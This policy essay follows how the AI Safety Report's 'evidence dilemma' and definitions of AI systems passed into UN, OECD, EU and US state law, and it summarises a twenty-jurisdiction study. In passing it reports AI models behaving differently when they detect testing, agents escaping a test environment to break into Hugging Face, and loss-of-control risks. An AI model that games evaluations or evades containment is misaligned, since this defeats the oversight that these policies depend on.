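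Bommasani and colleagues also widen what counts as evidence. In medicine, officials often look for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. The science of AI is too immature for such trials to be the only standard, so they include simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with the history of other industries. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

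The nuclear example is right in principle but makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is. Physicists can predict an explosion because they have a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. No comparable theory predicts what a language model will do once it is ten times more capable. A simulation of an AI accident is some evidence, but it depends much more on its builder's assumptions than a nuclear prediction does.

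Reporting systems work well for harms that are frequent and fairly small, such as bad medical advice, because regulators can spot a pattern after a few hundred cases. But if the first case could be a catastrophe, a report would come too late to prevent it. For risks like that, governments depend on tests before release, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

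The California report also shows how quickly the evidence can change. It appeared as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June. According to the final version, evidence grew in those three months that AI could help novices with biological and other weapons, and that it might become hard to control. In April, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, about eight months after Newsom's veto, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Most of the new evidence came from companies' own reports, which gives both sides some support. Waiting had produced information, but only because a few companies chose to publish it.

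Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have all since called for and begun to introduce measures to produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They add that it is too early to judge how useful these measures are.

### Does the frame excuse weak evidence?

Other critics think the evidence dilemma makes it too easy to act on bad evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many recent predictions about powerful AI rest on stories and improvised models. It cites the Safety Report's account of the dilemma as an example of the claim that evidence isn't really necessary. Casper and colleagues quote a related point about the chance of disaster from human-level AI from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*: "We have no past data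 to calibrate our predictions."

The forum post is unfair to the Safety Report. Bengio wrote about acting on "limited evidence", which is more than no evidence. Governments routinely act on limited evidence. For example, a health ministry that orders flu vaccines for next winter has to guess which strains will spread.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, offers a more interesting reply by comparing science to a court of law. Courts exclude rumours, even informative ones, because admitting them would lead to worse mistakes overall. Science is similarly strict about what it accepts, so it reaches the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, many decades before scientists agreed that it was happening. Policy that can use only what science has formally accepted will sometimes come very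 late.

But Arrhenius is famous because he turned out to be right. Many people have made confident predictions ahead of the evidence and been wrong, and essays about foresight rarely mention them. His example shows that early arguments can be good, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the good ones at the time.

The critics have a stronger case when they object that the dilemma sets no minimum standard of evidence. The model shows why this is a problem. Suppose someone imagines a harm of 10 million units and gives it a probability of one in 10,000, with *s* still at 0.3. Waiting then has an expected loss of about 300, so the government should accept a loss of 20 to act at once. The model doesn't require evidence for either the harm or its probability, so anyone can use it to justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster.

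Opponents of regulation can do the same. If they claim that a rule has a small chance of destroying a country's entire technology industry, the calculation favours them. The sensible response to both sides is to ask what supports their estimates, and to demand more support for more burdensome measures. A plausible concern is enough to justify asking a company to report accidents, but banning a type of model needs much more support. The 2024 article and Casper and colleagues both made a similar point, and the Safety Report could make it too without recommending any particular policy.

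Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. This keeps officials from blaming AI for risks that existed anyway. Some opponents of new regulation use the same idea to argue for waiting. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. The concept helps officials decide what to measure, but they still have to decide how long to wait for the results.

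### Have the incidents of 2026 settled anything?

The 2026 Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, which Bengio and colleagues described as uneven. They considered it robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For others, especially those from future systems, it came from theory, modelling and laboratory studies. The term "evidence dilemma" covers all of these cases, although governments face a very different choice in each.

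The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could leave a test they were supposed to stay inside and attack another company. Before then, a sceptic could reasonably have called this risk speculative. Afterwards, the question was which precautions would have stopped the agents, and governments could no longer justify waiting for proof that such an attack was possible.

The evidence also came quickly. METR published its investigation in August, and the UN Panel published its brief in September. METR could presumably count the agents and follow their messages only because it had access to OpenAI's records, and Casper and colleagues want the law to require that kind of access. The damage was small compared with what people fear from more capable systems, so in the model's terms the world learned a lot while *s* was still low. That was partly luck, and other warnings may come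 with more damage.

The incident did much less to settle whether people could permanently lose control of AI. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause this, though they were improving in relevant areas. The fact that agents broke into one company and were then stopped is a reason to raise the estimated risk. But people who put it at 1% and people who put it at 20% can both raise their estimates and still disagree, so the dilemma remains. On the model's numbers, most of them should still favour gathering more evidence.

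In its lawsuit over the break-in, California alleges that the attack was foreseeable, which would mean that OpenAI had enough evidence to take better precautions beforehand. Courts regularly decide such questions, and they don't require conclusive proof of a danger before they expect a company to guard against it. If the state wins, developers will have a reason to act on limited evidence even where no regulator has told them to.

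For ordinary cyberattacks, in which people use AI to break into systems, the dilemma had mostly disappeared before 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. It was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. But familiar defences, such as fixing known flaws quickly, are worthwhile either way, so a government can promote them without knowing the answer.

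Jobs are closer to the first row of the table. Employment statistics appear regularly, and any harm is likely to build up over months or years, so governments have time to respond. Waiting while watching the figures closely is defensible for measures that a government can introduce quickly, but less so for retraining programmes, which take years to set up.

The dilemma is still most severe for biological weapons. A single successful attack could do most of the harm before anyone responded, and a government can't run a realistic experiment to find out how likely an attack is. In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. The tests had not shown that the models would do so, and the companies accepted the burden of precautions that may prove to have been unnecessary.

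## How wording passes from one document to the next

The phrase "evidence dilemma" went from the Safety Report to the UN Panel's report in about a year and a half, and most of the steps are public. Officials can worry about the dilemma without knowing who named it. The definition of an "AI system" has a longer history, from the OECD in 2019 through EU law to the same UN report. One critic thinks drafters have gradually removed human beings from the definition.

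### The trail of "evidence dilemma"

This example begins with the first full edition of the Safety Report, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates to 29 January 2025 in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). Eight days later, Modern Diplomacy's article about the report, *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025), used "evidence dilemma" as a section heading.

For the next year, people who used the phrase generally said where it came from. California's expert report quoted the dilemma in full in June 2025. In July, an article in the journal *Science* on evidence and AI policy credited the phrase to the Safety Report and summarised both sides of the argument. The article had close ties to the Safety Report, since its first author had helped to write the report and its acknowledgements thank Bengio. After the second edition came out in February 2026, the law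 firm Wiggin still wrote of "what the Report calls the 'evidence dilemma'".

The meaning could change even when a document credited its source. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* credits the Safety Report's authors, but attributes the dilemma to the lack of a consistent international baseline for managing AI risks. Bengio and colleagues had attributed it to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that companies keep to themselves. A common baseline would be useful, but a government could have one and still not know whether a risk is real.

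The credit is vaguer in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. It discusses the 2026 Safety Report and then, in the same paragraph, attributes the "AI evidence dilemma" to the difficulty of assessing the risks of a fast-moving technology. The quotation marks signal that the phrase is borrowed, but the sentence doesn't name its source. The phrase now describes a difficult task rather than a choice between two bad options. The article mentions an American executive order of June 2026, so it probably appeared too late to be a source for the UN Panel, which published on 1 July. A disclaimer states that the opinions are the authors' own, so the article's use of the phrase doesn't mean that the OECD has adopted it.

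The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the phrase "evidence dilemma" in three places and cited the Safety Report for it in one. In the executive summary, the panel wrote that policymakers "face an evidence dilemma", without putting the phrase in quotation marks or citing a source. It ended a section on testing by calling the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", again without a source. In the governance chapter, on page 42, it explained the dilemma and cited the 2026 Safety Report.

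The summary omits the credit because it has no references at all. The web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered the summary in the UN's six official languages, but the full report only in English and French. Diplomats who read the summary in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore saw the phrase without its source.

The UN Panel's summary mentions the danger that evidence will arrive too late, but leaves out the Safety Report's warning that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. The governance chapter contrasts deciding now with waiting, but doesn't spell out that a hasty policy could do harm.

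At the launch, Bengio told reporters that governments face "what has been called an evidence dilemma", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. His own Safety Report had used that term, though he didn't mention this.

The press office changed "dilemma" to "challenge". According to the press release from the United Nations (2026), the Panel "identifies a crucial evidence challenge", and the Panel's web page repeats the sentence almost word for word. Neither explains the change, though someone may have found "challenge" plainer. "Challenge" is also more accurate here, because the problem described is that policymakers need evidence and may get it too late to act, with no drawback to acting early that would make it a dilemma. The verb matters more, because "identifies" suggests that the Panel discovered a difficulty that Bengio's experts had described 17 months earlier.

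In *AI explained*, the UN News guide for the public, Daniel Dickinson writes that governments face "what experts describe as" an evidence dilemma. He does not name the experts, but the passage opens "According to the UN panel" and he never mentions the Safety Report, so most readers will attribute the term to the Panel's experts rather than to the Report.

Dickinson's explanation nearly reverses the original. The Safety Report says that governments often have to decide before they have much evidence. In the guide, Dickinson writes that policymakers need reliable data before they introduce regulations, but that the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exist. Casper and colleagues blame the delay on this attitude that evidence should come first.

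### How a phrase loses its author

The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of forgetting "obliteration by incorporation". When an idea is new, writers name its source because readers wouldn't otherwise know what they were talking about. Once everyone in a field knows the idea, a citation looks fussy and writers leave it out. Later readers see the idea without a source and take it for common knowledge. Biologists, for example, don't cite Watson and Crick whenever they mention that DNA is a double helix. Merton also described a related mistake, in which people credit an idea to the later author they first read it in. A reader who learned about the evidence dilemma from the UN's guide could easily credit the idea to the UN.

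The phrase has gone through only part of the process Merton described. He had in mind ideas that whole disciplines had absorbed, usually over much longer than 17 months. Punctuation is a rough measure of how far the phrase has gone. The law firm used quotation marks and named the source, the article on the OECD's website and the UN's guide kept the quotation marks without naming the source, and the UN Panel's summary dropped both. Much of the attribution was lost because summaries rarely have footnotes and press officers have little space, rather than because the phrase had become familiar.

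The missing credit matters mainly because it makes one source look like several. An official who read about the dilemma in the Safety Report, on the OECD's website, in the UN Panel's summary and on UN News might conclude that four bodies had independently reached the same view of the problem she faces. All four accounts come from one group of experts, so any flaw in the argument is in all of them.

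### Ministers' own words

The phrase is much easier to find in assessments, briefings and explainers than in government statements. When ministers discuss the same problem, they tend to use other words.

In February 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, appeared at the New Delhi summit with Bengio and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) has a transcript. Teo said that badly targeted rules could both slow innovation and give citizens "a false promise" of protection. That is one half of the evidence dilemma, and arguably a better statement of it than the Safety Report's, since it explains who gets hurt when a measure doesn't work. The Australian minister Andrew Charlton has argued the other half, saying that the time to deal with AI systems that cheat and deceive is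 "while it's still confined to the testing lab". Both ministers could have reached these views without reading the Safety Report.

At the launch of the first full edition, the French minister Clara Chappaz praised Bengio's team and called research "the fundamental pillar" of work on AI safety, according to a UK government press release. Her remarks supported having an assessment, and she could have said the same about almost any findings.

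The UN Panel wrote its report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, and delegations from 163 countries came, so the phrase should have caught on most easily there. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists several recurring themes in the official summary, including divides between countries, infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation. The timing of regulation isn't on that list. The list is only a selection, but it suggests that delegates had more to say about who benefits from AI than about when to regulate it.

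A minister or a summit declaration could still have used the words. The words are less likely to appear in a statute, because laws impose duties, and a description of the legislators' predicament belongs in a preamble at most.

### Four definitions of an AI system

Definitions are easier to trace than slogans, because drafters usually start from an earlier text and change a few words. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared four official definitions of AI and marked the edits. The first two come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that adopted a widely used recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised its definition in November 2023.

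| Text | Objectives | Autonomy | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | Infers how to generate outputs, now including content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Infers how to generate the same outputs |
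| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" | Systems "perceive, learn and act"; outputs now include actions |

The 2019 version refers to people twice, as the source of the objectives and, by implication, as the designers. By 2026, the wording no longer refers to them.

In March 2024, the OECD published a memorandum explaining its 2023 changes to the definition of an AI system. It added "content" to cover generative AI. It dropped "human-defined" because people don't always write down a system's objective. A language model, for instance, can pick up an implicit objective from its training data. But the memorandum also states that the objectives can always be traced back to a human who started the system's development. The OECD evidently didn't think the change relieved developers of responsibility, but someone who reads only the definition can't know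 that, because the definition doesn't include this statement.

The EU's lawmakers borrowed openly. Recital 12 of the AI Act says its definition of an AI system should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. Borrowing also went the other way. The Commission's 2021 draft included "human-defined objectives", as the OECD's text then did, but it already listed "content" among the outputs, more than two years before the OECD added it.

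The UN Panel cites no source for its definition, but the wording points to the OECD's 2023 version. The two share nine consecutive words, "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations", a match too long to be accidental. A shared two-word phrase such as "evidence dilemma" is much weaker evidence of copying, since two people could easily come up with it independently. For that phrase, the reference on page 42 confirms the source.

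The same nine words are in the EU Act, so we can't tell from them which text the Panel's drafters used. "Varying degrees of autonomy" sounds like the EU's version, while "autonomy and adaptiveness" sounds like the OECD's. Salvaggio writes that the Panel removed "designed to operate", which is true only if the drafters started from the EU's text. If they started from the OECD's, those words were already gone. Both possible sources mention objectives, so the drafters left those out whichever text they used.

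### Does the definition hide the developers?

Salvaggio argues that a definition that leaves out people will carry a "blind spot" into the policies that governments base on it. He also objects to the claim that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data", saying it describes machines as if they were people. He thinks this wording serves the industry because it draws attention to what a system can do and away from who built it to do that.

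Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly accuses thousands of single parents of fraud. An official who was thinking of the OECD's original definition would naturally ask who set the objective, and might discover that a manager had told the developers to catch as many cases as possible. An official who thinks of the software as something that perceives, learns and acts is more likely to ask what went wrong with it. The difference is small, but it can add up as a definition is copied into many documents.

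The word "erases" in Salvaggio's title is still too strong. The UN Panel writes elsewhere that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio also quotes a sentence in which the Panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, though he thinks the rest of the report undermines it. The definition begins "broadly speaking", so it reads more like an introduction for newcomers than draft legislation.

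A law can hold developers responsible without mentioning them in its definition of an AI system. The EU AI Act, for example, defines "provider" and "deployer" separately and gives each of them duties.

Salvaggio could reply that people copy definitions without the text around them. The OECD's memorandum supports him. It said clearly and publicly that a human always stands behind the objectives, yet neither of the later definitions included this. If a ministry copies the UN Panel's definition into its procurement rules, it will probably leave out the remarks about private firms too. The Panel could fix this in its next annual report by adding a clause to the definition, such as "which people design and deploy for purposes they choose", without making it less scientifically accurate.

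Salvaggio is less convincing about motive. He thinks the definition reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. But 40 people put their names to the report, and nothing published shows which of them wrote that paragraph. Textbooks have long described AI systems as agents that perceive and act, so the wording has an ordinary source unrelated to existential risk. Bengio also expressed a view much like Salvaggio's at the launch, where he told a journalist that AI "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it "under societal rules and incentives", according to the UN transcript.

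### How the words get across

Haste probably explains some of the copying. Ressa told reporters that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, and people writing that quickly reuse existing wording. She also said that the most contested findings needed the most negotiation, and that with 40 members "you build toward the center". The phrase "evidence dilemma" had already appeared in two editions of the Safety Report and favors neither acting nor waiting, so it would have been easy to agree on. The reference list includes the 2026 Safety Report twice, as numbers 10 and 21, which suggests that different people drafted different parts and nobody had time to merge their sources.

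Members also brought their own material. A box explaining why chatbots can be fluent and wrong adapts an article that Bernhard Schölkopf, a member of the UN Panel, had published with Léon Bottou the year before. Both are named on the page, whereas the link for the evidence dilemma is the shared chair, Bengio, which readers will notice only if they know who he is. The UN, the OECD and the EU also each nominated an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report who could have brought its vocabulary back to their organisation, though there is no evidence that any of them did.

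The influence of staff on wording is harder to trace than that of members. The UN Panel thanks three people from the United Nations University for help with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Any of them could have suggested a familiar term from their own organisation. The drafting staff answer to the Panel's members on content and language, to protect the Panel's independence. The Panel describes no such arrangement for its three communications officers, who work for the UN's technology office. If they wrote the press release, the scientists may never have seen the change from "dilemma" to "challenge".

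Summaries and press releases probably have the most influence on what a phrase comes to mean, because far more people read them than read the full report. Each time someone shortened the evidence dilemma for a wider audience, they dropped the warning about bad policy first. This need not have been deliberate, since "the evidence may come too late" is easy to grasp and makes a good headline, while the risk of an ineffective rule takes another sentence to explain. But the shortening consistently shifted the phrase from a balanced choice between two risks towards an argument for acting quickly.

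The published texts can show the order of events and, where the wording is distinctive, who copied from whom. Finding out why a drafter left out the objectives or why a press officer avoided "dilemma" would require dated drafts with the comments people made on them.

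## How far the terms have entered law

Few binding laws define general-purpose AI, and those that do usually use wording closer to earlier legislation than to the Safety Report. Statutory definitions help decide which companies have duties, so legislators choose the words more carefully than press offices do for statements that bind no one. This makes a law's wording better evidence of which earlier texts were relied on.

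### A study of twenty jurisdictions

In their working paper of August 2026, Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have to govern AI models built elsewhere. They call these "AI middle powers" because they matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of frontier models. Five are in Europe (the EU itself, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland), seven in Asia and the Middle East (India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and one in Oceania (Australia). The sample excludes the United States and China. The team used California's threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier developer. France and Canada qualify as middle powers because published third-party estimates put Mistral and Cohere, their best-known AI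 companies, below that threshold.

The team chose the twenty for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read. It also scored them on economic weight, defence, computing resources and other measures, to check that they covered a wide range. France scored highest, with 8.15 out of 10, and Kenya lowest, with 3.42. The sample isn't random, and the team warns against generalising from it.

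Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, and accepted no summaries or news reports as sources. A law, bill, strategy or guidance document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class such as generative AI, or if it contained a provision that responds to a risk specific to general-purpose AI. Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. The team based its definition of loss of control partly on the Safety Report. It excluded military AI and nearly all voluntary industry commitments. In all, 101 documents qualified.

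The team extracted every provision in these documents on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, it recorded who has the duty, how firmly it is worded and whether the document is binding. The team recorded 382 provisions and 205 "confirmed absences", where a completed search had found nothing. An AI model, Claude Opus, helped with about four fifths of these records, and a researcher checked each provision against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

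The method has some weaknesses. Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well, so they used AI to translate documents in those languages and checked the results by translating them back. This weakness matters most for South Korea, one of the study's two most important cases. Also, a government that has written more provisions does not necessarily have more demanding rules, and the documents don't show whether anyone obeys them.

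### Many definitions, few of them binding

All of the twenty jurisdictions except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland define general-purpose AI or a sub-class of it in at least one document. But only 42 of the 101 documents contain such a definition, and most of these define something narrower than general-purpose AI. Of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 27 use "generative AI" and 13 use "large language model". Only 8 use "general-purpose AI", and 6 use "foundation model".

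More than two thirds of the definitions don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the core of the Safety Report's definition. Many describe AI by what it produces. Singapore's framework for generative AI does this, so it covers a small image generator but not a very versatile model that generates no content. Such a definition is easy to apply but would be a poor way to find the models that most worry Bengio's experts.

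Definitions are rarest in binding law. Twenty of the 101 documents are binding, and only five of those define the class: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Framework Act of 2025, the Korean decree that implements it, an Australian online safety standard, and a resolution by the council that governs Brazil's courts. (The paper's reference list labels the Brazilian resolution "soft law", so the count may be four.) Of these, only the European and Korean texts impose duties on companies that build models. The Australian standard applies to suppliers of internet services, and the Brazilian resolution to the courts' own use of AI.

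The other fifteen binding documents impose duties without defining the class, which is often reasonable. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. A law against sexual images of children can cover AI-generated images without defining the kind of model that made them. A definition matters much more if the duty falls on developers, who need to know before training a model whether the law will apply to it.

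Some governments have defined a class of AI without regulating it, as the United Arab Emirates did in a 2025 white paper and Singapore did in its 2026 guidelines on personal data. Most definitions come with at least some provisions, but these are usually in guidance, strategies or bills that nobody can yet enforce.

### Similar subjects, very different force

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own, though two of those ten, France and Germany, rely on EU law.

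Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Eleven of them have at least one provision on each of the four subjects. Japan, Kenya and the EU are among them, but the EU can fine a developer, whereas Japan and Kenya have no binding law on general-purpose AI.

The contrast is sharpest for AI evaluations, where the team found 136 provisions but only six in binding law. Only two of the six require the company that built a model to test it, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper's abstract omits the Korean one, stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Incident reporting is similar, with only three provisions in the sample setting both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are European, and the third applies to Brazil's courts.

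These figures probably understate the pressure on companies, because they are counts of texts and can't show how far people obey them. A Japanese expert told the team that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also makes some of its requirements conditions for selling AI to the government, so a supplier that ignores them can lose the contract. In the Emirates, a bank that disregards the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, although the guidance isn't legally binding.

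A more serious problem is that the team built its framework partly from EU law. It took its definition of general-purpose AI and its four subjects from the EU AI Act, the OECD's work and the G7's Hiroshima process, and then found that the EU covered those subjects most completely. A country that dealt with the same dangers differently would look less active than it is. The team acknowledges this bias and tried to reduce it by setting a lower severity threshold for systemic risk than the EU does and by accepting definitions of sub-classes such as generative AI.

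The pattern also held when the main analysis was repeated without the twelve documents that qualified for the study only because they define generative AI by its output. This suggests that those documents didn't create the pattern, but it doesn't test the choice of the four subjects. The finding that little is binding is less affected by this problem, because a document's legal status doesn't depend on European ideas about AI.

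### California and New York regulate "frontier" models

The American states that regulate the most advanced AI have chosen different terms, though California's advisers started from the Safety Report. In their June 2025 report for the governor, Bommasani and colleagues credited the Safety Report for dividing risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. But they described these as risks of "foundation models", noting that the EU calls such models general-purpose AI. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide for developers, uses both terms, writing "GPAI/foundation models" throughout.

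California's legislators passed Senate Bill 53 three months after the advisers' report. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that explain why the legislature acted. Several copy the advisers' principles almost word for word, including one that begins "In building a robust and transparent evidence environment". Another refers to "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The advisers had listed the same three, in the same order, when summarising the Safety Report. They had also listed effects on the labour market, but the legislators left these out, along with the whole category of systemic risks.

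Two of the Safety Report's three headings reached a Californian statute through the advisers' report, but they appear only in the statute's findings, which impose no duties. The assessments also can't be the reason the bill existed, because its sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025, three weeks before the first full edition of the Safety Report came out.

The binding part of the California law depends on its definitions. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Both quoted phrases were also in the definition that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, but the EU later dropped them. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training computation, including any later fine-tuning, exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

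The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
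- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions don't match the categories in the findings. If criminals used a model to plan a cyberattack and directed every step themselves, the Safety Report would call it malicious use, but the attack wouldn't meet the law's second condition. Mass unemployment, however severe, could not count as a catastrophic risk because it involves no single incident of death or property damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would also have fallen far short of the threshold for damage.

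One exemption seems more likely to reflect the advisers' influence. It excludes risk from information that people could find in a similar form without a foundation model. This applies the idea of "marginal risk" from Bommasani and colleagues, though the statute doesn't use the term. Legislative bargaining also shaped the definition of "catastrophic risk". A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exemption among several amendments to the bill, along with one that merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that definition.

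New York then copied California. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment replaced New York's computing-power test for a large developer with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "foundation model", "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" almost exactly as California does.

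New York also repeats California's finding about catastrophic risks, but leaves out the phrase "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", which is the wording closest to the Safety Report. The phrase was easy to drop because nothing in the law depended on it. New York kept the definitions because every duty relies on them.

Illinois also regulates frontier models, through SB 315. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits.

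Laws with the same vocabulary can still impose different duties:

| Law | Models covered | Training computation | Deadline for developers to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" |
| South Korea's Framework Act and decree | High-performance AI | 10^26 operations, plus two further tests | None as of July 2026 |
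| California's SB 53 | Frontier models | More than 10^26 operations | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | More than 10^26 operations | 72 hours |

A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's stricter rules but none of the other three. California and New York define a serious incident in nearly the same words, but a developer whose frontier model caused one would have 15 days to report it to California and three days to report it to New York. Both states would require a report within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

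The American definitions are broader than the EU's in one respect. The European definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* quotes in full, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. California and New York have no such exclusion, and both require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using frontier models inside the company. This requirement is sensible because companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

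### China's terms

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators, the interim measures of 2023, apply to "generative artificial intelligence services". They define the technology by its ability to produce text, images, audio, video and other content. This definition is closer to the many definitions of generative AI in the twenty-jurisdiction study than to the EU's or California's.

In September 2024, a national standards committee published the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. It separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application, and a second version in 2025 added indirect risks from its use, such as effects on society. These indirect risks are a little like the Safety Report's systemic risks, but the inherent risks overlap with both of the report's other categories because they include unreliable answers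 as well as deliberate attacks on a model.

Similar wording in an English translation would be weak evidence that the Safety Report influenced Chinese officials, because a translator who knows the report may use its terms for Chinese phrases that the officials arrived at independently.

### Whose wording did legislators use?

The definitions in the twenty-jurisdiction study resemble the EU Act's more than the Safety Report's. The most common feature, which Schwab and colleagues found in 22 of the 52 definitions, was training on large amounts of unlabelled data. Of the two texts, only the Act mentions this kind of training in its definition. Both mention a variety of tasks, but fewer than a third of the 52 definitions do. If a later law refers to self-supervised training or sets a threshold for training computation, the Act is the more likely source.

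This evidence is limited because some of the documents, from 2022 or 2023, predate both the final Act and the interim Safety Report. Anyone who describes a large language model is also likely to mention its training data, whatever they have read. The Act has also had less influence than its reputation suggests. Apart from the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has adopted the Act's category of general-purpose AI models by name. Governments have more often borrowed its older category of high-risk systems, which depends on what a system is for.

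They have also taken up some of the dangers in the Safety Report without using its words. The study found four different approaches to loss of control. Emirati ethics documents forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a way to shut a system down at once. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice tells developers when not to proceed. No two of these share a threshold. A search for "loss of control" could miss several of them, but their variety also makes it hard to attribute them to any one assessment.

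The "evidence dilemma" may likewise have influenced California's law more than the law's wording suggests. The legislators' findings don't use the phrase, but the law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, much as the governor's advisers had recommended after quoting the dilemma. The legislators could have wanted transparency for other reasons, including public trust, which their findings also mention. Still, this is a more plausible case of influence than a government web page that repeats the phrase, since the argument led to a recommendation that became a legal duty.

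### Are definitions an early stage of binding law?

It may be too soon to draw strong conclusions from the shortage of binding definitions. Governments often try out an idea in a strategy or guidance document before they legislate, and many of the documents in the study are less than three years old. A definition in a strategy may therefore be an early version of one that later becomes law.

California's legislature turned parts of its advisers' non-binding report into law within three months. According to the statute's findings, major developers had already begun to publish safety plans voluntarily, but not consistently enough, so the legislature required large developers to publish them. The statute also made the industry's name for such a plan, a "frontier AI framework", a legal term. Bills before the legislatures of Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require developers to assess risks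 and evaluate their models. If all four passed, the proportion of provisions in binding law would rise noticeably.

But many drafts have not become law. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature since May 2023. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they didn't expect their country's bill to advance in its present form, and that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. In Japan, guidance may not be a step towards law, because companies already follow it.

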